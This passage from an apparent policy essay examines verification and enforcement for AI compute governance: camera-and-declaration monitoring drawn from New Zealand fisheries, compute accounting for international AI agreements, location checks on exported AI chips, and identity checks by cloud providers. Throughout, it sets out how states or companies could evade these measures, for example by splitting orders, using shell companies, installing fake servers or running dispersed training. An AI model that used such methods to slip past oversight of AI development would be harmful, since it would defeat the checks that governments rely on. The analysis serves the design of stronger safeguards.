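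Officers also typically decide when to start recording, or at least have to remember to. Skippers have to switch their cameras to active too, but they also send in a catch log and their boat's position. If the log shows a haul at noon and there is no video from noon, the ministry knows that footage is missing. A police force could similarly compare dispatch records with recordings. Whether missing footage can be detected this way seems at least as important as the type of person being filmed, although no trial has compared the two systems directly.

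### Who controls the camera and who sees the footage

The New Zealand government owns the camera equipment on the boats, and a contractor maintains it. Skippers can watch the live picture in the wheelhouse but cannot choose which footage to submit. Sanford, a large seafood company, called this "a state surveillance system" in its crews' workplace. For many of the crew, the boat is also home for months of the year.

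The fishing industry has had some success in changing the camera rules. The Ministry for Primary Industries (2025) announced that from 18 December 2025 cameras no longer had to record while a boat was at anchor or drifting. Officials presented this as a clarification of the rules, but a conservation group had warned that such exemptions would create blind spots. Even if there is little to see on an anchored boat, the change shows that an organised industry, unlike car thieves, can legally reduce coverage.

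Some owners avoided cameras by giving up the fishing methods that required them. This was the main reason officials lowered their estimate of the number of boats needing cameras from about 300 to 255. For example, owners who caught rock lobster in pots and also used set nets stopped using the nets. This is displacement by method, and it may be a good result if nets kill more dolphins than pots do.

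Access to the footage has caused an even longer argument. A bill before Parliament in 2026 would have permanently exempted the footage from New Zealand's freedom of information law and set fines of up to NZ$50,000 for anyone who broke the conditions of a disclosure. The reasoning was that operators who feared bad publicity might provide less accurate information. The Office of the Ombudsman accepted that this was a real concern in *Ombudsman's comments on Fisheries Amendment Bill* (2026). The ministry can't easily review thousands of hours of video, so it depends on honest reports to find incidents. But existing law already lets it withhold footage for that reason. The Ombudsman argued that a total ban would mainly stop the public from seeing the worst failures of the industry or the ministry.

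The Ombudsman's argument seems stronger. By July 2025 the ministry had answered only 18 requests for footage, and written summaries had generally been enough (New Zealand Law Society, *Fisheries Amendment Bill*, 2026). In June 2026 the select committee learned that the bill would not progress before that year's election, according to Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026).

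The government has also offered boats a benefit in return for being monitored. Skippers normally have to bring most commercial species ashore, because nobody can check what they throw back. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) sets out how boats with cameras or observers would get more freedom to return fish to the sea. Environmental groups and some others objected that this would encourage waste. But the incentive is useful to a regulator, because a company that benefits from having a camera has a reason to keep it working.

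### Cameras and declarations in AI data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar combination of declarations and checks. Inspections like those described earlier would use security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips stay where they are. Unlike most of the technical alternatives, these inspections could start immediately if governments allowed the inspectors in.

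A camera in a data centre could show a lorry at the loading bay, a technician opening a server, or someone tampering with a power meter. It could not show what the chips were computing, because a rack training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. It also could not show someone copying a model over the network, or any activity at an undeclared site.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors have to check both that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. Cameras help with known data centres by protecting the inventory and any measuring devices. The rest needs other methods, such as security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national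 intelligence.

#### Accounting for chip-hours

Compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart call it, is the closest equivalent to a skipper's log. The operator keeps a register of everything its chips have done. Inspectors verify as much of the register as they can, then work out whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a prohibited training run.

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10²⁵ operations, which take about 7 million chip-hours on H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 90% of its declared work, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained each month, and the operator would need nearly ten months to complete one forbidden run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same 10% gap would allow a run every month. Larger sites therefore need proportionally tighter accounting, and several sites working together have to count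 as one.

Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the declared jobs, rather than all of them, on computers that both sides trust. If an operator disguised a forbidden run as 300 ordinary jobs, inspectors who re-ran 1% of all jobs would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. If the operator declared the same run as ten large jobs, the chance would be under 10%, so inspectors would do better to sample by chip-hours than by job.

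This resembles reviewing a sample of fishing trips, but the checks are much harder. A reviewer can recognise a bird on sight, whereas Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to pass a partial re-run is an open problem. If each re-run exposed a false job only half the time, the 95% chance of detection in the example would fall to 78%. That might still deter a company but might not satisfy a rival government.

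#### Missing chips and hidden sites

A country could put cameras in every declared data centre and build another one in secret. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and covert sites may be hard to find. Cameras at declared sites would then also make it harder to move declared chips to a hidden site.

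The inventory has to be very accurate. If factories have produced a million H100s and inspectors find 98.5% of them, 15,000 are missing. Some of those will have broken, and owners may have scrapped others without keeping records. But 15,000 working chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about 19 days. Operators could also spread them over several small sites, since developers are getting better at training one model across many locations. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites with about 5,000 chips could take part in a large distributed run.

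#### What a government stands to lose

Fishing boats are a poor guide to how a government would respond. A skipper loses little by reporting an albatross, but a government that had decided to train a forbidden model would lose the whole project by declaring it, so H in the inequality above would be very large. Cameras and declarations would then work only if they exposed the violation soon enough for other countries to respond, and those countries might not agree on what to do. Baker and colleagues suggest reducing the ambiguity by treating a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

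The fishing evidence is more relevant to governments and companies that mostly intend to comply. They may be tempted to understate the size of a training run, leave out an awkward test result or describe a borderline project generously. A moderate chance of being checked could be enough to keep them honest in their declarations. That would also leave fewer discrepancies, making the remaining ones easier to investigate.

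Control of the cameras would be more contentious in a data centre than on a boat. An operator who owned them could substitute old footage, and an inspector who owned them could use them to spy. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides vet monitoring devices and limit what they can collect. Cameras are less intrusive than most such devices, particularly if they cover only doors, loading bays and the outsides of racks. The footage would probably not be made public, so nobody outside the agreement could tell whether the inspectors were doing their job. Rival governments could partly make up for this, since each would have good reason to examine the other's footage closely.

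Companies may accept monitoring more readily if they gain from it, as New Zealand's skippers might. Baker and colleagues note that if exporters could verify how foreign customers used their chips, governments might be able to replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

Much of the technology still needs years of development, and Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes, including voluntary ones with AI companies. Pilots would show whether the equipment works and how often it raises false alarms, but voluntary ones would be a poor test of deterrence because companies with the least to hide are likely to be the ones that volunteer. In New Zealand, the skippers who volunteered for cameras were already reporting nearly twice as many birds per hook as other skippers.

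## Would tracking AI chips deter smuggling or only document it?

Tracking would probably deter some of the resellers and server companies that divert chips, because they do business in places where police can arrest them and suppliers can cut them off. It would do much less to deter buyers in China. How much smuggling it prevents will depend mostly on what happens after a chip fails a location check, and the main American proposal says little about that.

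### How many chips reach China

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the way companies sell them makes the rules hard to enforce. Most of the chips are American designs made abroad, and the designer often does not sell directly to the company that will use them. A chip may first go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is a chance to divert it. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

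The intermediary may look respectable. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips into China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia.

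Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. She does not name the source, but it may well be the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled up to the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's total AI compute. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The two figures would match if the 450,000 chips averaged about one and a half H100-equivalents each.

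Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000. That would be almost all of the total at the low end of the range, 45% at the median and 19% at the high end. We can't tell from the known cases which estimate is closest, because they were presumably the easiest to find.

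### How a chip can show where it is

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known site sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key held in its hardware, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody prepared the reply in advance. The server then calculates how far away the chip could possibly be:

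maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2). Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the signal travelled only through fibre, the limit is about 1,000 km. Indirect cables, routers and the chip's own processing also take time, so the chip is usually closer. A cautious regulator would still use 1,500 km, because that limit holds whatever route the signal took.

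An operator can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive early, so the test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Hainan, an island in southern China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so no reply from there could reach a Singapore server in under 13 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules Hainan out, but a 40-millisecond reply might come from China or from a Singapore data centre with a bad connection. The timing has to be much tighter near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply within a millisecond to rule out a chip in China.

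Pings from several servers narrow the area further. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of China, but not to distinguish between two nearby data centres in Malaysia.

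Location is also only part of what an export control agency needs to know. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who has it and what they use it for. Pings help only with the first, so a chip that a Chinese company rents remotely will pass every location check.

The method also depends on identifying the chip reliably. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by small variations in its hardware instead, and they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Government-backed smugglers would be a harder test than any done in a laboratory so far.

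### Pings compared with inspectors

In CSET's report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compare five categories of tracking methods: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network connections or pings. They argue that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They found that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

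The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods' costs and how many diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is unsurprising, since another ping costs almost nothing and another inspection means sending someone to a foreign data centre. Getting the same result in every scenario is some reassurance that it does not depend on one doubtful number. But the scenarios all come from one model, so they are not independent evidence, and they would all be wrong if the model made pings too hard to fool.

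Pings can also reveal a missing chip much sooner than inspections can. If inspectors visit every six months, a chip that leaves at a random moment will be gone for three months on average before anyone could notice. A weekly ping would reduce that to a few days.

Unlike a ping, an inspector can find out who runs the building and whether the equipment in it is real. *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the British think tank BISI, describes operators passing audits with replica servers that do not work while the real ones are elsewhere. Inspectors could catch this by switching on some of the servers rather than just counting them. If 100 of a site's 1,000 servers are fakes, an inspector who tests 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). Feldgoise and his colleagues recommend physical inspections as a supplement to pings, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

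Feldgoise told Tavenner that location checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them. The added cost could deter some smuggling, but he thinks exactly how much is "unknowable".

Governments may be able to measure, at least roughly, how much tracking deters smugglers. They could phase in chip tracking by country or by chip model, as Stockholm phased in its subway cameras, and compare black-market prices for tracked and untracked chips.

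### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. An amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June has the same deadline. The first version, from May 2025, allowed 180 days.

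Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including site audits, company statements and pings. This choice could matter more than anything else in the Act. Only two of the methods CSET assessed met its criteria, and company statements were not among them.

A second stage would be slower. Rehman points out that Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and two more to decide whether to require them, so they might not arrive until about four years after the Act passes. The Act would also let Commerce keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them, but would not require it to. Without that record, investigators would find it harder to work out who was supposed to have a missing chip.

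The Act is close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip measures that senators planned to add. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved adding three export control bills, the last sign-off that congressional leaders needed. Leaders expected to release the text within days. The details, which will determine how strong the checks are, could still change.

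Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If the ban works, Blackwell chips will sell for more on the black market, making smuggling more tempting just as tracking begins.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Potentially infeasible" is hard to defend. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia has reportedly told a congressman privately that it could do what the Act requires. "Untested" is fairer, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner shows little about how the checks would work on chips held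 by smugglers.

The association also argues that costly, unproven features could make foreign customers trust American chips less. According to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, some technology companies disagree and have signed a letter supporting the Act. One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks, so its support is not very strong evidence.

Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could compromise the systems the chips power. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) likewise argues that the features would create a new target for attackers, and objects that putting the Act into the defence bill has cut debate short.

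The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, would not reveal the customer's data or models, and would contain no back door or kill switch. Chip operators already record far more about each chip, including its power use and temperature.

This answers the privacy complaint well but is less convincing about what might come later. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early IAPS paper in favour of such checks, suggested that regulators might one day remotely lock or slow down chips found in restricted places. Critics therefore have some reason to expect tracking to lead to remote control. But remote control is also the most direct way to penalise whoever is using a chip that fails a check.

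A third objection is that a chip's location means little by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true and limits what tracking can achieve, but tracking is still useful. If a chip is supposed to be in Singapore and its presence there can no longer be verified, that deserves an investigation, whoever was using it.

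### What happens after a failed check

In Newark, cameras started to make a difference when an operator could send a patrol car reserved for responding to what the cameras showed. Chip tracking does not yet have dedicated responders to act on what it detects.

The Act would require companies to tell BIS, the US export control agency, when a check fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the forbidden countries. They would first get a reasonable time to repair the mechanism or verify the result. The first organisation to learn of a problem may therefore be a company that wants to keep the customer. A penalty for failing to report would help only if BIS could discover failed checks some other way.

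Most alerts would also be ambiguous. A smuggler is unlikely to let a chip in China respond to a ping, so the usual sign of smuggling will be a chip that stops responding. Legally held chips also stop responding when someone unplugs a server or a network fails. Suppose that a million tracked chips sit in 125,000 servers, and that 0.5% of the servers stop responding each month for innocent reasons. That would produce 625 false alerts a month, while ten investigators who can each resolve five cases a month would get through only 50.

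Investigators could do much better by grouping alerts by customer. If 500 servers that one new company bought last spring all stop responding in the same week, investigators should call that company before they look into scattered faults, however many there are. But someone still has to make the call and visit the site. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says BIS has "extremely constrained resources", which has made a crackdown on smuggling almost impossible. More alerts will not fix that, and they could make it worse if staff learn to ignore them, as Newark's camera operators learned not to report what they saw.

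Prosecutions have been slow. In August 2025 the US Justice Department charged two people in California with using their company to illegally export AI chips and other technology to China. The alleged exports began almost three years earlier, in October 2022. The department moved faster against a Texas company that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips from October 2024. Its owner pleaded guilty a year later. Two cases cannot establish a typical delay, and they exclude smugglers who haven't been caught. But both businesses were in the US, and prosecuting a reseller in a third country would normally take longer.

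Faster alerts would shorten only the time it takes to detect a diversion. Prosecutors would still need to show who diverted the chips and that they knew it was illegal, and they cannot establish either from a ping. By the time of a conviction, the chips may have been training models for a year or more.

#### Stopping the next delivery

A supplier can respond sooner than a court by refusing to send more chips. If the 8,000 chips that went to Russia had left in equal monthly batches, and the supplier had stopped deliveries after a failed check at two months, about 5,300 of them would never have arrived. The supplier would only have to decide that the customer could not account for the chips it already had, not prove a crime. Stopping deliveries works best against large schemes that keep using one buyer, and worst against a shell company that places a single order and disappears.

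Knowing about resales would also help. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS require notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership for controlled chips. A supplier could then withhold deliveries from everyone in the chain who could not explain a missing chip, not only from the last company on the paperwork.

Losing their supply would penalize resellers soon enough to affect their next decision. A failed check changes very little for the Chinese buyer, because American officials cannot retrieve a chip from Shenzhen and the buyer's own government is unlikely to punish the purchase. Buyers might pay more, since resellers would charge for the added risk, and some buyers might decide the chips were no longer worth the price.

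#### Chips that need permission to run

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America. It would require operators to have a licence for advanced chips, and each chip would have to pass a check before it could connect. If a smuggled chip could not pass that check, it would be useless to the buyer.

This would be the closest chip tracking comes to a speed camera, because the rule is clear enough for a machine to apply and no investigator is needed to impose the penalty. It would probably deter buyers far more than the present Act could, if they could not disable it.

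Mistakes would also do much more harm. A network fault that creates some paperwork under the present Act could shut down an honest hospital's computers under automatic licensing, and an attacker who took over the licensing system might shut down thousands of sites at once. A long grace period would reduce the first danger, but it would also let smugglers use the chips until it ran out. Lawmakers would need much better evidence about false alarms before making automatic licensing compulsory.

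### Known trackers and hidden ones

Hidden LoJack trackers reduced car theft in the United States, where thieves could not tell which cars had one. In Mexico, thieves could tell, and some thefts moved to other states. The effect of trackers on chip smuggling may likewise depend on whether smugglers know which chips have them.

Nvidia's current system is closer to the Mexican one. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that "neoclouds" outside the US, which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to verify the location of their chips for government audits (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Because the requirement applies to neoclouds, a smuggler can try a university or a manufacturer instead.

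The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. According to Voltgrid News, the signed reports that the tool relies on work only on the Blackwell generation and its successor, Vera Rubin, and Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a company that refuses. Smugglers could move to H100s and H200s, which are slower but still useful. Displacement could be larger than the 18% in the Mexican study, because a dealer in stolen parts there needed the same model of car, whereas someone training an AI model can often use a larger number of older chips.

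Universal tracking would eventually remove most of these alternatives. The Act's requirement would probably apply to exports from late 2027 at the earliest, and most chips already abroad would stay untracked until they wore out. The requirement covers chips that companies export openly, but BISI notes that Chinese companies operating in the US can legally buy the same chips there. Unless makers fitted those chips with the same mechanism and had somebody check them, smugglers could buy chips in the US and carry them out. Others would rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

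The US already has something like the American version of LoJack. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that officials had secretly put location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) lists chips and servers from Dell, Super Micro, Nvidia and AMD among those tracked. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, the trackers go only into shipments already under investigation and can help build criminal cases.

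As with LoJack, a few hidden trackers could deter repeat offenders. If 5% of consignments contained a tracker, a smuggler who sent 50 would have a 92% chance of shipping at least one. Large smuggling rings would face the greatest risk, and they matter most for China's total compute. The calculation assumes that smugglers do not find the trackers, but a smuggler who repacks every server is more likely to find one than a car thief in a hurry.

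Neither car study tested what happens when stolen goods end up where police can't recover them. LoJack led American police to the stolen car, but a chip tracker that stops transmitting on the way to Shenzhen leads them, at best, to the last reseller who had the chip. Combining disclosed location pings on all new chips with a few hidden trackers in risky shipments should therefore deter resellers better than either would alone, but only if suppliers and investigators act on what they find.

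## What could identity checks and usage records at cloud providers catch?

Identity checks at cloud providers could catch a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips from one company to train a very large model. They would miss almost everything people do with a few chips, and a determined government could avoid them by splitting its orders, renting through other companies or using its own machines. But they can reveal who is renting a chip that has never moved, which chip tracking cannot do.

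### Who gets checked

Most cloud customers would not notice the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim propose, because the checks apply only to customers whose total use is approaching a threshold. In 2023 they suggested setting the threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which cost an estimated $50 million to train.

A provider would ask such a customer for its registration documents and the names of its directors and board members. It would also need the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would check all this against government registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

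The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. The suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having board members with close ties to a country of concern, having funding from an unclear source, and requesting far more compute than today's leading models need. A well-known developer with ordinary plans might therefore never appear in a report, although the provider would keep a record of the sale for investigators.

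Egan and Heim would add a separate export rule barring providers from selling above-threshold compute to blacklisted companies without a licence. Identity checks and usage records don't prohibit any sales themselves, but the checks would let providers follow the rule.

### Counting chip-hours

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 manages in a real training run. Then a run at the threshold takes

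10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The customer needs about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days, or 2,400 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $140 million. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the job needs 40 megawatts.

The provider will know about an order this large well before the job starts. Egan and Heim point out that chips are scarce enough that large customers book ahead, that contracts of this size go through a sales team, and that developers want their chips in one tightly connected cluster.

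The table compares this run with two smaller jobs, whose sizes I have made up for illustration.

| Job | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | 29,000 | 100 days | 69 million | 100% |
| Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) | 64 | 3 days | 4,608 | 0.007% |
| Running a finished model for a small group | 8 | 30 days | 5,760 | 0.008% |

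The fine-tuning job costs about $9,000. Someone could use a job that size to adapt an open-weight model for fraud or hacking, and the order would look like any small company's. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of harmless customers. Egan and Heim accept this limit and leave such risks to other safeguards.

The gap may matter more now than it did in 2023. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a smaller model can, within limits, match a larger one if given more computing time per problem. A dangerous capability might then never require a run near the threshold. Providers could look for unusual bursts of computing by customers running finished models, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out. They think a burst would be more informative when combined with software that flags dangerous content. Such software needs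 some access to what the customer is doing, which Egan and Heim's scheme deliberately avoids.

#### When the warning arrives

For customers whose needs are unclear at the start, Egan and Heim suggest automatic warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

In the example above, those warnings would come on days 50 and 80. By day 80, the customer could have downloaded a copy of the partly trained model and would need only 14 million more chip-hours to finish it elsewhere. Shutting off access that late would inconvenience a well-funded customer but would be unlikely to stop it. Checking the customer when it places the order is much more useful, and the warnings are best treated as a backstop.

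Regulators would also have to set the period that a running total covers and decide whether all chip-hours count towards it. A company that rents 2,900 chips to answer customers' questions will reach 69 million chip-hours after 1,000 days, even if it trains nothing. Experiments complicate the count too, because a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run needs.

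They would also have to keep adjusting the threshold. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in three years. Egan and Heim therefore want regular reviews, which could also lead to a higher threshold if society became better at coping with powerful models.

### American rules and bills

The US government began trying to require such checks in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia had broken into its networks. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes how the plan stalled when the industry objected, then revived as officials began to worry about AI.

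The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarises the rule that BIS proposed in January 2024. Providers would have to run an identification programme for foreign customers and report transactions that could let a foreigner train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Allison and Triolo, each report would cover the expected amount of compute, the start and end dates, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The rule also extended to resellers, and the government could order a provider to close an account.

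This proposal was broader than Egan and Heim's scheme because it would have required providers to identify even foreign customers who rented very little compute, but narrower because it would have exempted American customers.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but Commerce does not appear to have issued one. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks did not depend on Biden's order because they came from an earlier order by Trump.

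Congress has taken a different approach. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreigners to have an export licence to use controlled technology over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, still listed it in August.

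The interim rule of November 2026 covers some of the same activity without new legislation from Congress. It sets a licence threshold of about 760 H100s for data centres serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also applies when an operator changes its customers after the chips arrive, and that it counts data centres together if they are "linked", meaning that they share work and data as a unified whole.

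The word "linked" could matter a lot. Suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator is below the limit, but together the 7,500 chips could in principle perform 10²⁵ operations in 39 days. If the customer connects them for one training run, do they become linked, and if so, would any of the operators know? BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on how it adds up sites.

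The rule also depends on what the seller knows. American export law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a seller dealing with a Singapore company may honestly not realise that its parent is in Shenzhen. Without something like Egan and Heim's ownership checks, the rule will mostly catch customers who are open about who they are.

### What banks have learned

Banks have checked their customers for decades, and their experience suggests that such rules need enforcement. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the rule for over a decade and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and Egan and Heim report that filings then rose sharply. The amount was trivial for a large bank, so filings probably rose more because banks learned that regulators would punish anyone at all. This fits the evidence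 that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers also began splitting larger sums across days or accounts. This is called structuring, and Congress eventually made it a crime. A cloud customer could similarly divide a large project among several accounts.

Shell companies have been harder to deal with. International standards call for firms that sell them to verify the customer's identity. In a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether firms did so. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries. They varied the emails at random, so that some appeared to come from customers who should have aroused suspicion. Nearly half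 of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and over a fifth did not ask for any.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Telling firms what the rules were did not make them more likely to comply.

If half of all providers don't check identities, a customer who tries five at random has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one that doesn't. Finding one would be harder in the cloud market, because few companies can supply thousands of advanced chips and a regulator could test all of them with false identity documents.

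Shell companies would still be a problem for an honest provider. Egan and Heim hoped that a rule requiring American companies to disclose their real owners to the Treasury, starting in January 2024, would help. But the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule in March 2025.

It is hard to say how much banks' suspicious activity reports achieve. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, found that law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports in its sample. That figure may understate their use, because the banks had an interest in a low number and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed investigators at six law enforcement agencies in 2020, and about seven in ten said they had used bank reports in their work. So most reports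 probably never help an investigation, but the collection as a whole is useful to investigators. Neither figure measures how much money laundering the system prevents.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022. A scheme covering a few very large cloud customers would cost a tiny fraction of that.

The small number of customers is also the best reason to hope that cloud checks would work better than bank checks. An agency that received a few dozen reports a year could investigate each one properly. If it only required providers to store records, many would probably go unused, just as officers in Ashby's study often never requested the railway footage.

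### Where else a customer could go

A provider's records cover only its own customers. Someone who wants to avoid the checks can spread the work across several providers, rent from a company outside the scheme, or buy chips and run them privately.

#### Several providers at once

If the 10²⁶-operation run were split equally among three providers, each would handle a third of the total, too little to trigger the 50% or 80% warning. But each provider's sales team would notice a customer renting nearly 10,000 chips. With 100 providers, each would rent out about 290 chips and charge $1.4 million over 100 days, which is unremarkable for a business customer.

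Training one model on chips in so many places is difficult because the chips normally exchange huge amounts of data, and the connections between sites are slow. Large companies have managed it between their own data centres, which they can join with very fast links. Training over the ordinary internet is less advanced. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect finished a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents, using about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1,700 times less than the threshold in the example. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of this kind were still roughly a thousand times smaller than the leading companies' runs, but growing faster.

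Dispersed training was therefore a difficult way to build a leading model when those estimates appeared. It is a more realistic way to evade low thresholds, and the gap between it and the training of leading models may be closing. Ansari adds that software for recognising AI training becomes less accurate when the work is spread across providers.

Providers could compare customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, but the authorities have allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats. The bigger weakness is that the method finds only matches, so a customer that used a different shell company for each provider would escape detection unless the providers had correctly identified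 the same owner behind all of those companies.

#### Foreign clouds and private clusters

In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, according to Allison and Triolo. American rules could therefore reach much of the market, but customers who dislike them can use providers elsewhere, including Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba. Egan and Heim concede that if the US acts alone, it could push privacy-minded customers towards countries with weaker rules.

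Washington has some influence over those providers because many of them need American chips. Egan and Heim suggest that Washington could ultimately threaten to withhold the chips from countries or companies that refuse to run similar checks. It would have less influence over a provider that used Chinese chips.

Private clusters are a larger gap, since no cloud provider is involved. Egan and Heim would consider making companies keep the same records on their own large projects, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. The companies would also be reporting on themselves, so a regulator would need the inspections and chip accounting described earlier.

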